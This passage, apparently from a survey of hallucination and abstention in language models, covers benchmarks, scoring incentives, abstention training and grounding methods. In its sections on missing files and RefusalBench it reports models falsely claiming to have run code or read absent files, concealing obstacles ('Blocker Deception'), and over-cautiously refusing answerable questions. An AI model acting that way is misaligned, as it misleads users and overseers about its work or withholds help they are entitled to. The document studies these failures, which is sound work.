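RAG is supposed to cause some of this drop, because a model should decline less often when it has the answer in front of it. But models also answered many questions whose passages didn't contain the answer. Gemini's figures are hard to interpret, because a model that declines every question when given no passages may be reacting to the form of the request more than to what it knows.

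The researchers suggest that any supplied text makes a model more confident. A weak passage is usually on the right topic, so it tends to contain the kind of names and dates the user is asking for. If someone asks who designed a certain bridge and the passage names only the engineer who repaired it, the model can easily give that name as the answer. In terms of Nguyen and colleagues' margin, the passage may raise the score of the most likely answer without raising the score of "I don't know". This last step is a guess, because Joren and colleagues did not look inside the models. Training that rewards guessing, which the next section explains, would make the problem worse.

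An operator could have the assistant decline whenever the text is insufficient, but it would then also withhold answers it would have gotten right. Joren and colleagues instead used a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The system declined when the predicted risk was too high. Compared with using the language model's estimate alone, this raised the share of correct answers among the questions answered, with maximum gains of 2% to 10% depending on the language model. The label did not improve results for Gemma on Musique.

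The combined score suits general-knowledge questions, where a correct answer is useful whatever its source. For questions about a company's own policy, declining is better whenever the text is insufficient, because even a correct guess would be unsupported.

### Declining for the right reason

Text can fall short in more ways than by leaving something out. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, took questions that models could answer from a passage and altered the question or the passage to introduce one of six defects:

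| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The question asks for a chief executive's name, which the text omits |
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | The text gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| False premise | The question concerns a "Mars division" that doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the text has two people's salaries |
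| No factual answer | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text has only their sizes |

The researchers had 176 ways of introducing these defects, at three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a competent model should answer despite the defect. At the other two, it should decline and choose a code for the reason. Four language models wrote the altered cases and checked one another's work, and the researchers kept only the cases that all four approved. An expert then reviewed 180 cases from each of the two resulting tests, accepting 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document cases. Some responses counted as mistakes on the multi-document test may therefore be due to faults in the test.

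Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. These scores count a refusal as correct only if the model also gives the right reason, so the other 27% in the single-document test can include questions that Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer but for the wrong reason.

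With a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined over 60% of the questions it should have answered. Its accuracy in naming the reason for declining was 54.1%. A company that counted only the first kind of mistake would choose this model and then find that it declines most of the answerable questions users ask, at least when the text has small flaws. Across models, the two kinds of mistake had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer of one usually made more of the other.

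Models recognised plainly missing information more easily than any other defect, but they also overused it as a reason. They chose it for about a quarter of all cases with a single document, including many where the real defect was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. The stated reason affects what the user does next. If an assistant reports that a document has no revenue figure when it has two different ones, the user will look for a figure instead of asking which one is right.

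The hardest defect was text at the wrong level of detail, which is a common form of partial coverage. Such text is on the right subject and has the right kind of numbers, so a model can easily produce an "average income" from two salaries.

Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 extra tokens to think improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Larger models did better in some model families but not others. Post-training had a clearer effect. In OLMo-2, an open model family, training on pairs of better and worse answers gave higher refusal accuracy than training on example answers alone, and at one model size it was 3.4 times as high. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the defects are artificial, so the exact rates are a poor guide to a current assistant.

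### A policy that covers two points out of three

The prompts in RefusalBench gave a model two choices, to answer or to decline. Real questions often have several parts, and the best reply then answers some parts and declines to answer others.

Suppose an employee asks, "How long is parental leave, how much notice do I have to give, and can I take it in separate blocks?" The company's policy provides 16 weeks of leave and requires eight weeks' notice, but it doesn't cover taking leave in separate blocks.

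| Kind of reply | Reply |
|---|---|
| Good | "You get 16 weeks, and you have to give eight weeks' notice. The policy doesn't cover taking leave in separate blocks, so ask HR before you plan around that." |
| Over-cautious | "The policy doesn't contain enough information to answer your question. Please contact HR." |
| Inventive | "You get 16 weeks, you have to give eight weeks' notice, and you can take the leave in blocks of at least one week." |

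The inventive reply is the most dangerous because two thirds of it is right. An employee who checks the first two points against the policy will probably trust the third. The rule about one-week blocks is also believable because other employers have similar rules, and the employee may arrange childcare around it. The over-cautious reply says nothing false about leave, but it withholds two answers that the policy gives plainly. If this happens often, people will stop using the assistant.

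The assistant could add, "Some employers allow this, but I can't tell whether yours does." This is a fair use of trained knowledge because the wording distinguishes it from the contents of the policy. The extra sentence might help someone drafting a request to HR, but it adds little for an employee who only needs the rule.

The measures described above would not distinguish the good reply from the inventive one. The inventive reply splits into three single-fact sentences, two of which follow from the policy, so CoPE would give it a grounded share of 67%. The good reply also has two sentences that follow from the policy. Its third point, that the policy doesn't cover blocks, is true, but no sentence in the policy entails it, so CoPE would probably count it as ungrounded too. The two replies would then get about the same score. An evaluator who checks answers claim by claim needs a separate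 rule for statements about what a document lacks.

A sufficiency test on the whole question has a different problem. The policy doesn't settle all three points, so the strict label is "insufficient", and a system that declines on that label will produce the over-cautious reply. The assistant should instead split the question and test each part, then answer the parts the text settles and say which part it doesn't.

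An omission can also answer a question if the document is meant to be complete on that point. If the policy lists the offices it applies to and the employee's office isn't among them, the policy probably doesn't apply there. But if it has no rule about blocks, the employee can't conclude that they are forbidden or that they are allowed. A model can't always tell whether a document is meant to be complete, so a designer who knows that a price list or a list of offices is complete should say so in the prompt.

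### Missing files and tools

In the extreme case, the text is missing entirely. A user may write "Summarise the attached report" and forget to attach it, or a program may send a prompt that still contains a placeholder such as "[customer complaint]" instead of the complaint. A model that summarises the missing report anyway has produced an input hallucination, which means it has invented or misreported the contents of a file, a tool's output or an earlier message.

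Anthropic tested for this in Claude Mythos Preview, one of its earlier models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of that model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks), describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked the model to do things it had no tools for, such as running code, reading a file or querying a database. The other referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders. Anthropic measured the share of replies in which the model neither claimed to have a missing tool nor invented a missing input.

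On one measure, 84.8% of Mythos Preview's replies avoided pretending to have something that wasn't there, so about one in seven did pretend. The model's honesty rate was 95.4% on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure. Resisting pressure to lie therefore seems to be a different skill from noticing that an attachment is missing, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

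The two sets also represent different risks. If a model falsely reports that it ran code and all the tests passed, a programmer may release untested software. An unfilled placeholder is more likely to come from a fault in an automated system, where one fault can affect thousands of requests and nobody reads the prompts. In both cases, there is no source to check the answer against.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. It reports that in an automated behavioural audit, the model was less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The audit covers many kinds of misbehaviour, and the card's section on honesty has no separate part for input hallucination, so the result can't be compared with the 84.8% to work out how much the rate has fallen.

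The new model's improvement at noticing missing files also didn't extend to every kind of missing information. On closed-book factual questions, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Because releases are this frequent and the measures change between them, a team that depends on this behaviour needs its own small test. The team can take 50 typical requests, remove the attachment or switch off the tool, and count how many replies mention the problem.

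Newer models don't always do better. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's launch post for two models released in November 2026, reports that both did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but that in two tests they were more likely to fail to mention an obstacle that had stopped them from doing the work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

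This failure can occur without any invented content. Suppose an agent has to compare this year's sales with last year's but can't find last year's file. It could write three accurate paragraphs about this year and never mention the comparison. Checking each claim would reveal no errors, because every sentence would be supported by its sources. But a manager reading quickly might assume that last year's figures contained nothing worth reporting.

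OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Operators of other assistants can write similar instructions, and they can also use the software around the model to check whether a file arrived, whether a placeholder still has its brackets and whether a tool returned an error. The software can stop a request with an empty attachment before it reaches the model, and it can list failed file reads and tool calls beneath the agent's report.

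## Deciding when to say "I don't know"

Software can detect an empty attachment, but it can't easily tell whether a model knows the answer to a closed-book question. Models often guess at such questions when declining would be better. Kalai and colleagues, whose 2025 paper includes the bound on rare facts described in the first section, give two reasons for this. Pretraining makes some false statements likely, and the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on current scoring methods.

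### Why pretraining leads to false answers

The first part of the argument compares writing an answer with judging one. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test made of questions with answers attached. Half of the answers are valid ones from ordinary language, and the other half are random picks from all the plausible wrong answers. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every answer a probability. The answer counts as "judged valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong answers to the question. They prove that

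error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers to a question. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the cutoff and the total frequency of those answers in real language. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever the two totals differ, the model could predict text better by scaling the probabilities of those answers up or down.

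The factor of 2 comes from the test's two halves. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes any error it wrongly accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the model wrongly rejects a valid answer, it gives that answer too little probability. A calibrated model must still give the answers below the cutoff the right total probability, so the missing probability goes to other answers there, nearly all of which are wrong.

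Suppose users ask a model for the birthdays of ten people, each equally often. The model learned eight of them in training and has never seen the other two, so for those two it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Each date for the two unfamiliar people has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects both true birthdays, which make up 10% of the test. Since δ is zero here, the bound is 2 × 0.10 − 2/364, or about 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

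The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" for both strangers. In this example, real language always gives the date, so δ would rise to 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero. A model that makes no errors can't be calibrated, because it has to depart from the language it learned from. Since a model doesn't have to be calibrated, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. For example, a program could answer some questions with a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood.

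A developer rarely knows what share of questions will concern facts missing from the training text, so the bound on rare facts uses the share that appear only once instead. Suppose ten training sentences give birthdays, four of them Ada's, four Ben's, one Cora's and one Dev's. Two of the ten sentences are about someone who appears once, so the singleton rate is 20%, and about 20% of further sentences should be about someone new. The full bound for such facts is

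error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With ten sentences, the third term is far larger than 1, so the bound is useless. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, it gives about 18% for a calibrated model.

This explains errors about birthdays better than it explains invented book and article references. Most real references appear more than once across web pages, CVs and journals, yet models have often invented false ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Some errors also come from how a model represents text. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as a few tokens instead of separate letters, and in ten trials it counted two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and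 counted one.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know, and it does reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored works against further progress. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while declining earns nothing. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

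"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so a model may still do better by guessing.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the last two rows, the prompt included a statement that only correct answers earn credit.

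| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini gets more questions right than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini gets slightly more right.

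In the same comparison, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 when told to guess, and got about 6 of them right and 56 wrong. By declining these questions, it had missed about 6 correct answers, a small loss compared with the 56 wrong answers it avoided.

### How confident a model should be before answering

Penalising wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

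p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test designer sets t = L/(1 + L) and solves for L, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. At 75%, answering and declining are worth the same. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would set the threshold at 67%, but the journal version has the correct figure.

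Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and the American SAT once did it. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is to state the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. They call a question with stated scoring an "open rubric" question. The second is for developers to add such penalties to the main benchmarks instead of creating new specialised hallucination tests.

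The same calculation works for an assistant. A wrong answer about a lift's maximum load can do far more harm than a wrong guess at an acronym, so an operator should require more confidence for questions about the lift. If a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

### What happens when the penalty is stated

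To test their proposal, Kalai and colleagues added a check to four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they agreed and declined to answer otherwise.

The first two columns of numbers show the effect of this check when the prompt contained only the question. They come from comparing the published scores with and without a penalty. The last two columns give the average score when the prompt included a penalty of 1.

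| Model | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions | Score without the check | Score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In all four models, the check prevented more wrong answers than right ones, but it also lowered accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check improved every score.

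The check would have improved the scores even if nobody had told the models about the penalty, since it removed more wrong answers than right ones. Without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, because the models declined to answer more often.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when the stated penalty was zero, but in that condition they changed it to pick the better of the two answers and never decline. The result shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy but leaves open whether declining has a downside.

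### Objections to the argument

Web search reduces the number of questions that a model has to guess at, but doesn't eliminate guessing. Some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, and ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails. Search also doesn't help a model that miscounts the letters in a word.

Some benchmarks already ask models how confident they are and measure their calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a poor measure of hallucination, because a model can be perfectly calibrated while answering every question wrongly, as long as it reports 0% confidence each time.

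They accept two other criticisms. Real users hardly ever state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well on open-rubric tests and still judge badly when to answer in ordinary use. An operator can partly solve this by putting a threshold in the assistant's instructions. Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined is also crude, because it has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably in the autumn" and treats a date that is one day off the same as one that is fifty years off.

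A bigger difficulty is that a penalty gives a model a reason to decline but doesn't help it recognize when it is likely to be wrong. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four models gave so many wrong answers without the check that they scored below zero. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

The claim about incentives is also hard to test. The experiments show that a developer's model would score lower on accuracy if it used the check, but not that developers have rejected such methods for this reason. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions even though this lowered its accuracy, so OpenAI can't have trained it for accuracy alone. Nobody has measured how much of today's guessing this incentive causes.

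### AA-Omniscience

One widely reported benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalise wrong answers. It is a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

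A second model sorts each reply into one of four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The benchmark then reports three measures:

accuracy = right / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

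net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The net score uses the rule from Kalai and colleagues with a penalty of 1, so it favours answering when the model is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right.

The first results, from 2025, show how much the choice of measure matters. For GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the wrong answers and net scores in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the wrong answers and hallucination rate are calculated from the accuracy and net score.

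| Model | Right | Wrong | Partially correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, Haiku the lowest hallucination rate and Opus the highest net score. Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5, but it declined a much larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the net score.

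Scores are now much higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removes questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest effort setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. It failed to give a right answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

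Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. But its net score is no higher than 64, the third-best score on the list, so its accuracy can't be much above 65%. It gives far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, but also fewer right ones. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much.

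The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 10 out of the 40 it didn't get right, or 25%. If a new version learns the answers to 20 of the questions the old one declined, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50%, even though it gives the same number of wrong answers.

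A company choosing between two such models should therefore start by considering how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy were 60%. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it would get about 1.6 questions in 100 wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score 67 and Carbon about 58. With a penalty of 3, Fable would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 and Carbon about 55. This assumes neither model would change its answers if told about the higher penalty.

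### Closed-book results from Anthropic

A newer model can answer more questions without becoming more reliable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 but had a slightly lower net score on closed-book questions. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, the newer model added slightly more wrong answers than right ones. An operator who needs at least 75% confidence would be better off with the older model on these questions, even though the newer one answers more of them correctly.

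*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, answered 60.1% of a hard question set called 100Q-Hard correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. If all its other replies were wrong, it answered 27% incorrectly, or about two wrong answers for every time it admitted to being unsure. It knew much more than the older Claude Opus 4.6, which got only 41% right, but it still guessed at most of the questions it couldn't answer.

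### Training a model to decline

Developers can use the same kind of scoring in training. In reinforcement learning, software samples several replies to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the better-scoring replies more likely. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward r for "I don't know". Answering then pays only if

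p − (1 − p) > r, which means p > (1 + r)/2

Researchers trained Qwen-3-4B, a small open-weight model, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four answers and an "I don't know" option. The second column below is calculated from the formula.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
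| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

As the formula predicts, the model declined more often when the reward for declining was higher. At a reward of −0.5, even a random guess among four answers is worth as much on average as declining, and the model never declined. It declined to answer 41% of the questions when the reward was 0.3.

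Training cut wrong answers from 27.3% to 10.3%, but it cut right answers by about as much, from 65.4% to 48.0%. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and nothing for declining, the trained model is no better than the original. It is better only if a refusal is valued well above a wrong answer, as it is with the reward of 0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

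The method can also make a model decline too often. Granite-3.3-2B, a smaller model from IBM, declined 78% of the questions when the reward for declining was 0, and all of them when it was 0.3. Before training, it got fewer than half of the questions right. If a model like that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it earns the most points by declining everything.

The opposite happened on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never declined these before training, so the software had almost no refusals to reward, and after training it declined none. Jha and colleagues then tried training it, before reinforcement learning, on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, these examples could teach the model to write "I don't know" but not when to do so. The final model got 35% right and 26% wrong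 and declined 39%. They report a loss of about 10 percentage points in accuracy compared with the untrained model. But reinforcement learning without the extra examples had raised accuracy to 66%, with 34% wrong. Compared with that version, the final model gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

### Leaving the decision to a separate program

A model can also answer every question while a separate selector chooses which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. It scored a right answer as 1 − t, a wrong one as −t and a refusal as 0. These are the scores from Kalai and colleagues' rule, each multiplied by 1 − t.

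To build the selector, they generated four answers to each of 2,000 quiz questions and marked them right or wrong against the accepted answers. They then trained an add-on to the model to predict whether a given answer to a question was right. They used another 500 questions to calibrate the predictions, so that answers given a 70% chance of being right would be right about 70% of the time. The system showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold t.

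They tested it with thresholds of 65% and 85% on new questions from the same quiz dataset, TriviaQA, and on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. The table averages the results across the two thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
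| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Use the model's own confidence, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Use the trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Decline everything | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector was clearly the best method on TriviaQA. Per 100 questions, it showed users about 26 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones. Selecting answers by the model's own calibrated confidence gave them only about 16 right answers, with almost the same number of wrong ones as the selector.

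The selector still withheld many right answers. Before calibration, filtering by the model's own confidence had let through about 46 right answers per 100 questions from the same set, along with 25 wrong ones, so the selector withheld at least 19 right answers per 100 questions. Some of this loss is unavoidable with a threshold of 85%, because even an answer with an 80% chance of being right should be withheld.

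The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues compared several versions, but the differences varied between training runs, and all the confidence intervals included zero. They point to a weakness in the method, which compares each reply's score with the average of the other replies to the same question. If none of the replies is a refusal, every score includes the same deduction of t, which cancels out, so the model learns nothing about how heavily mistakes are penalized. The same weakness could explain why Granite never learned to decline mathematics problems.

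On NQ-Open, every method did worse than declining every question. The researchers had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and used it unchanged, so its estimates were too high for the new questions. The marking also counted some correct answers as wrong because they were worded differently from the accepted ones. After a person reviewed part of the marking, the selector's NQ-Open score rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to show whether the selector helps. A team that builds a selector should calibrate it on questions from its own users and check it again when those questions change.

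### Counting the questions wrongly declined

For many assistants, the easiest method is an instruction to decline when unsure. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested such an instruction on 50 questions with supplied text. The model should have answered only ten of them. Without the instruction, GPT-4o answered when it should have declined on 30% of the 50 questions. With the instruction, that rate fell to zero, but the model also declined one of the ten answerable questions. An external check based on repeated answers, rewordings and overlap with the text blocked none of those ten, but it let through seven of the ten answers to questions whose sources disagreed, because the model had consistently repeated one side.

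With ten answerable questions, a rate of 10% is a single refusal, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. A test of a real assistant needs a few hundred answerable questions and must record refusals separately from wrong answers. The team can then repeat the declined questions, this time telling the assistant to guess, and count the correct guesses. If 10% are correct, as with GPT-5-mini, the assistant is declining the right questions. If 80% are correct and the operator has set a threshold of 75%, it is declining too often.

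## Making answers keep to their sources

An assistant's operator often wants its answers to stay within the supplied text, such as the company's own leave policy. The easiest way is to add an instruction to the prompt. Changing how the software picks each token takes more computation, because the model then has to run two or three times per token. Training the model takes the most work, but the finished model answers as fast as before.

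### Instructions in the prompt

An operator can restrict the answer to the supplied text, ask for quotations before the answer, allow "not stated" as a reply, and ask the model to label anything it adds from general knowledge. A prompt for the parental-leave policy could combine all four:

> Answer each part of the question from the policy below. First copy the relevant sentences. If the policy doesn't cover a part, say so. Put anything you add from general knowledge in a separate sentence that begins "In general".

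How much a restriction helps depends on the model and the request. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, five large models always obeyed it when the document was a single sentence. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) tested it with full passages on six open-weight models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their ordinary prompt already told the model to use the passage, and a stricter one told it to follow the passage even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge. On NQ-Swap, which uses the swapped-name passages from Longpre and colleagues, the stricter wording raised the average score from 56.9 to 60.3. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test whose passages support a false option, it raised accuracy from 63.6% to 64.8%. These gains are small, and the models still missed more than a third of the FaithEval questions.

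For open-ended requests, the best prompt that Tao and colleagues tried combined this restriction with a request to draw evenly on the whole text. Asking only for even use lowered the grounded share in English from 70.5% to 61.5%. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help much, since the answers were often less than half as long and covered less of the text. The combined prompt also raised the grounded share of summaries, from 83.2% to 90.5% for meeting transcripts and from 77.4% to 83.1% for a second dataset. A language model that graded them rated the meeting summaries slightly less relevant than before and the others slightly more relevant.

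Asking for quotations before the answer is promising because Sun and colleagues found that models copy well even from passages that contradict their trained knowledge. Software can also search the document for each quotation and catch any that the model invented. The quotations make the reply longer, though the operator can hide part of it from the user. A model can still copy a sentence correctly and then give an answer that doesn't match it, or quote the rule about 16 weeks of leave and miss an exception three pages later.

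Assistants can be told to reply "not stated" when a source lacks the answer, but they don't do so reliably. The FaithEval benchmark includes passages that lack the answer, with an instruction to reply "unknown" in that case. The six models Lee, Park and Lim tested did so only 44.1% of the time. Such an instruction can also make an assistant decline questions that the source does answer.

Labels for general knowledge help the reader, but they are weak evidence of where a statement came from. The model predicts the words "In general" the same way it predicts any others, and nothing records whether the next sentence came from its weights or from the policy. A model can therefore add general knowledge without labelling it. An operator can catch some of these cases by running a program such as CoPE on the unlabelled sentences and flagging those that the text doesn't support.

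### Context-aware decoding

If a model keeps falling back on its trained knowledge, an operator with access to its logits can strengthen the effect of the text directly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call their method context-aware decoding. For every token of the answer, the model runs once with the text and once without it, and the software combines the two logits:

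score = (1 + a) × logit with the text − a × logit without the text

The number a sets the strength, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In one of their examples, a passage lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. The model learned its facts before the last of these and answers that Argentina has won two. With made-up logits, the calculation for a = 0.5 looks like this:

| Answer | Logit with the text | Logit without the text | Score |
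|---|---|---|---|
| "Three" (document) | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| "Two" (memorised) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25 |

The passage had already moved both logits in the right direction, but not far enough. The formula extends that movement, so "Three" now has the higher logit. If these were the only two candidates, its probability would rise from 38% to 68%. At strength a, the document's answer leads by −0.5 + 2.5a, so any strength above 0.2 is enough here.

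With a = 1, the method raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on NQ-Swap from 9.6% to 37.7%. That model had no instruction training and, without the method, mostly ignored the passages. The largest FLAN-T5 model, which had such training, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the unaltered passages, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to FLAN-T5's earlier training on those questions.

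The formula doesn't account for whether the text is true. If the passage had claimed seven wins and produced the same logits, "Seven" would have had the highest score, 3.0. A scammer's page with a fake support number gets the same boost as the bank's own page. The method therefore suits documents that the operator controls, but it makes an assistant that searches the open web easier to deceive.

Context-aware decoding can also spoil an answer that the model's training and the passage both support. In one of Lee, Park and Lim's examples, the question is who plays Zoey in the film *I Love You, Man*, and the passage includes "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with ordinary decoding but answered "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding. The model had already learned the correct answer in training, so the passage added little to the actress's logit but a lot to the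 character's. Suppose the passage raises the actress's logit from 4.5 to 5.0 and the character's from 0 to 3.5. At a = 1, the actress scores 2 × 5.0 − 4.5 = 5.5 and the character scores 2 × 3.5 − 0 = 7.0.

Later versions are designed to avoid this damage. The table shows, in points, how three methods changed the average scores of Lee, Park and Lim's six models compared with ordinary sampling.

| Method | Passages that contradict trained knowledge | Ordinary passages |
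|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
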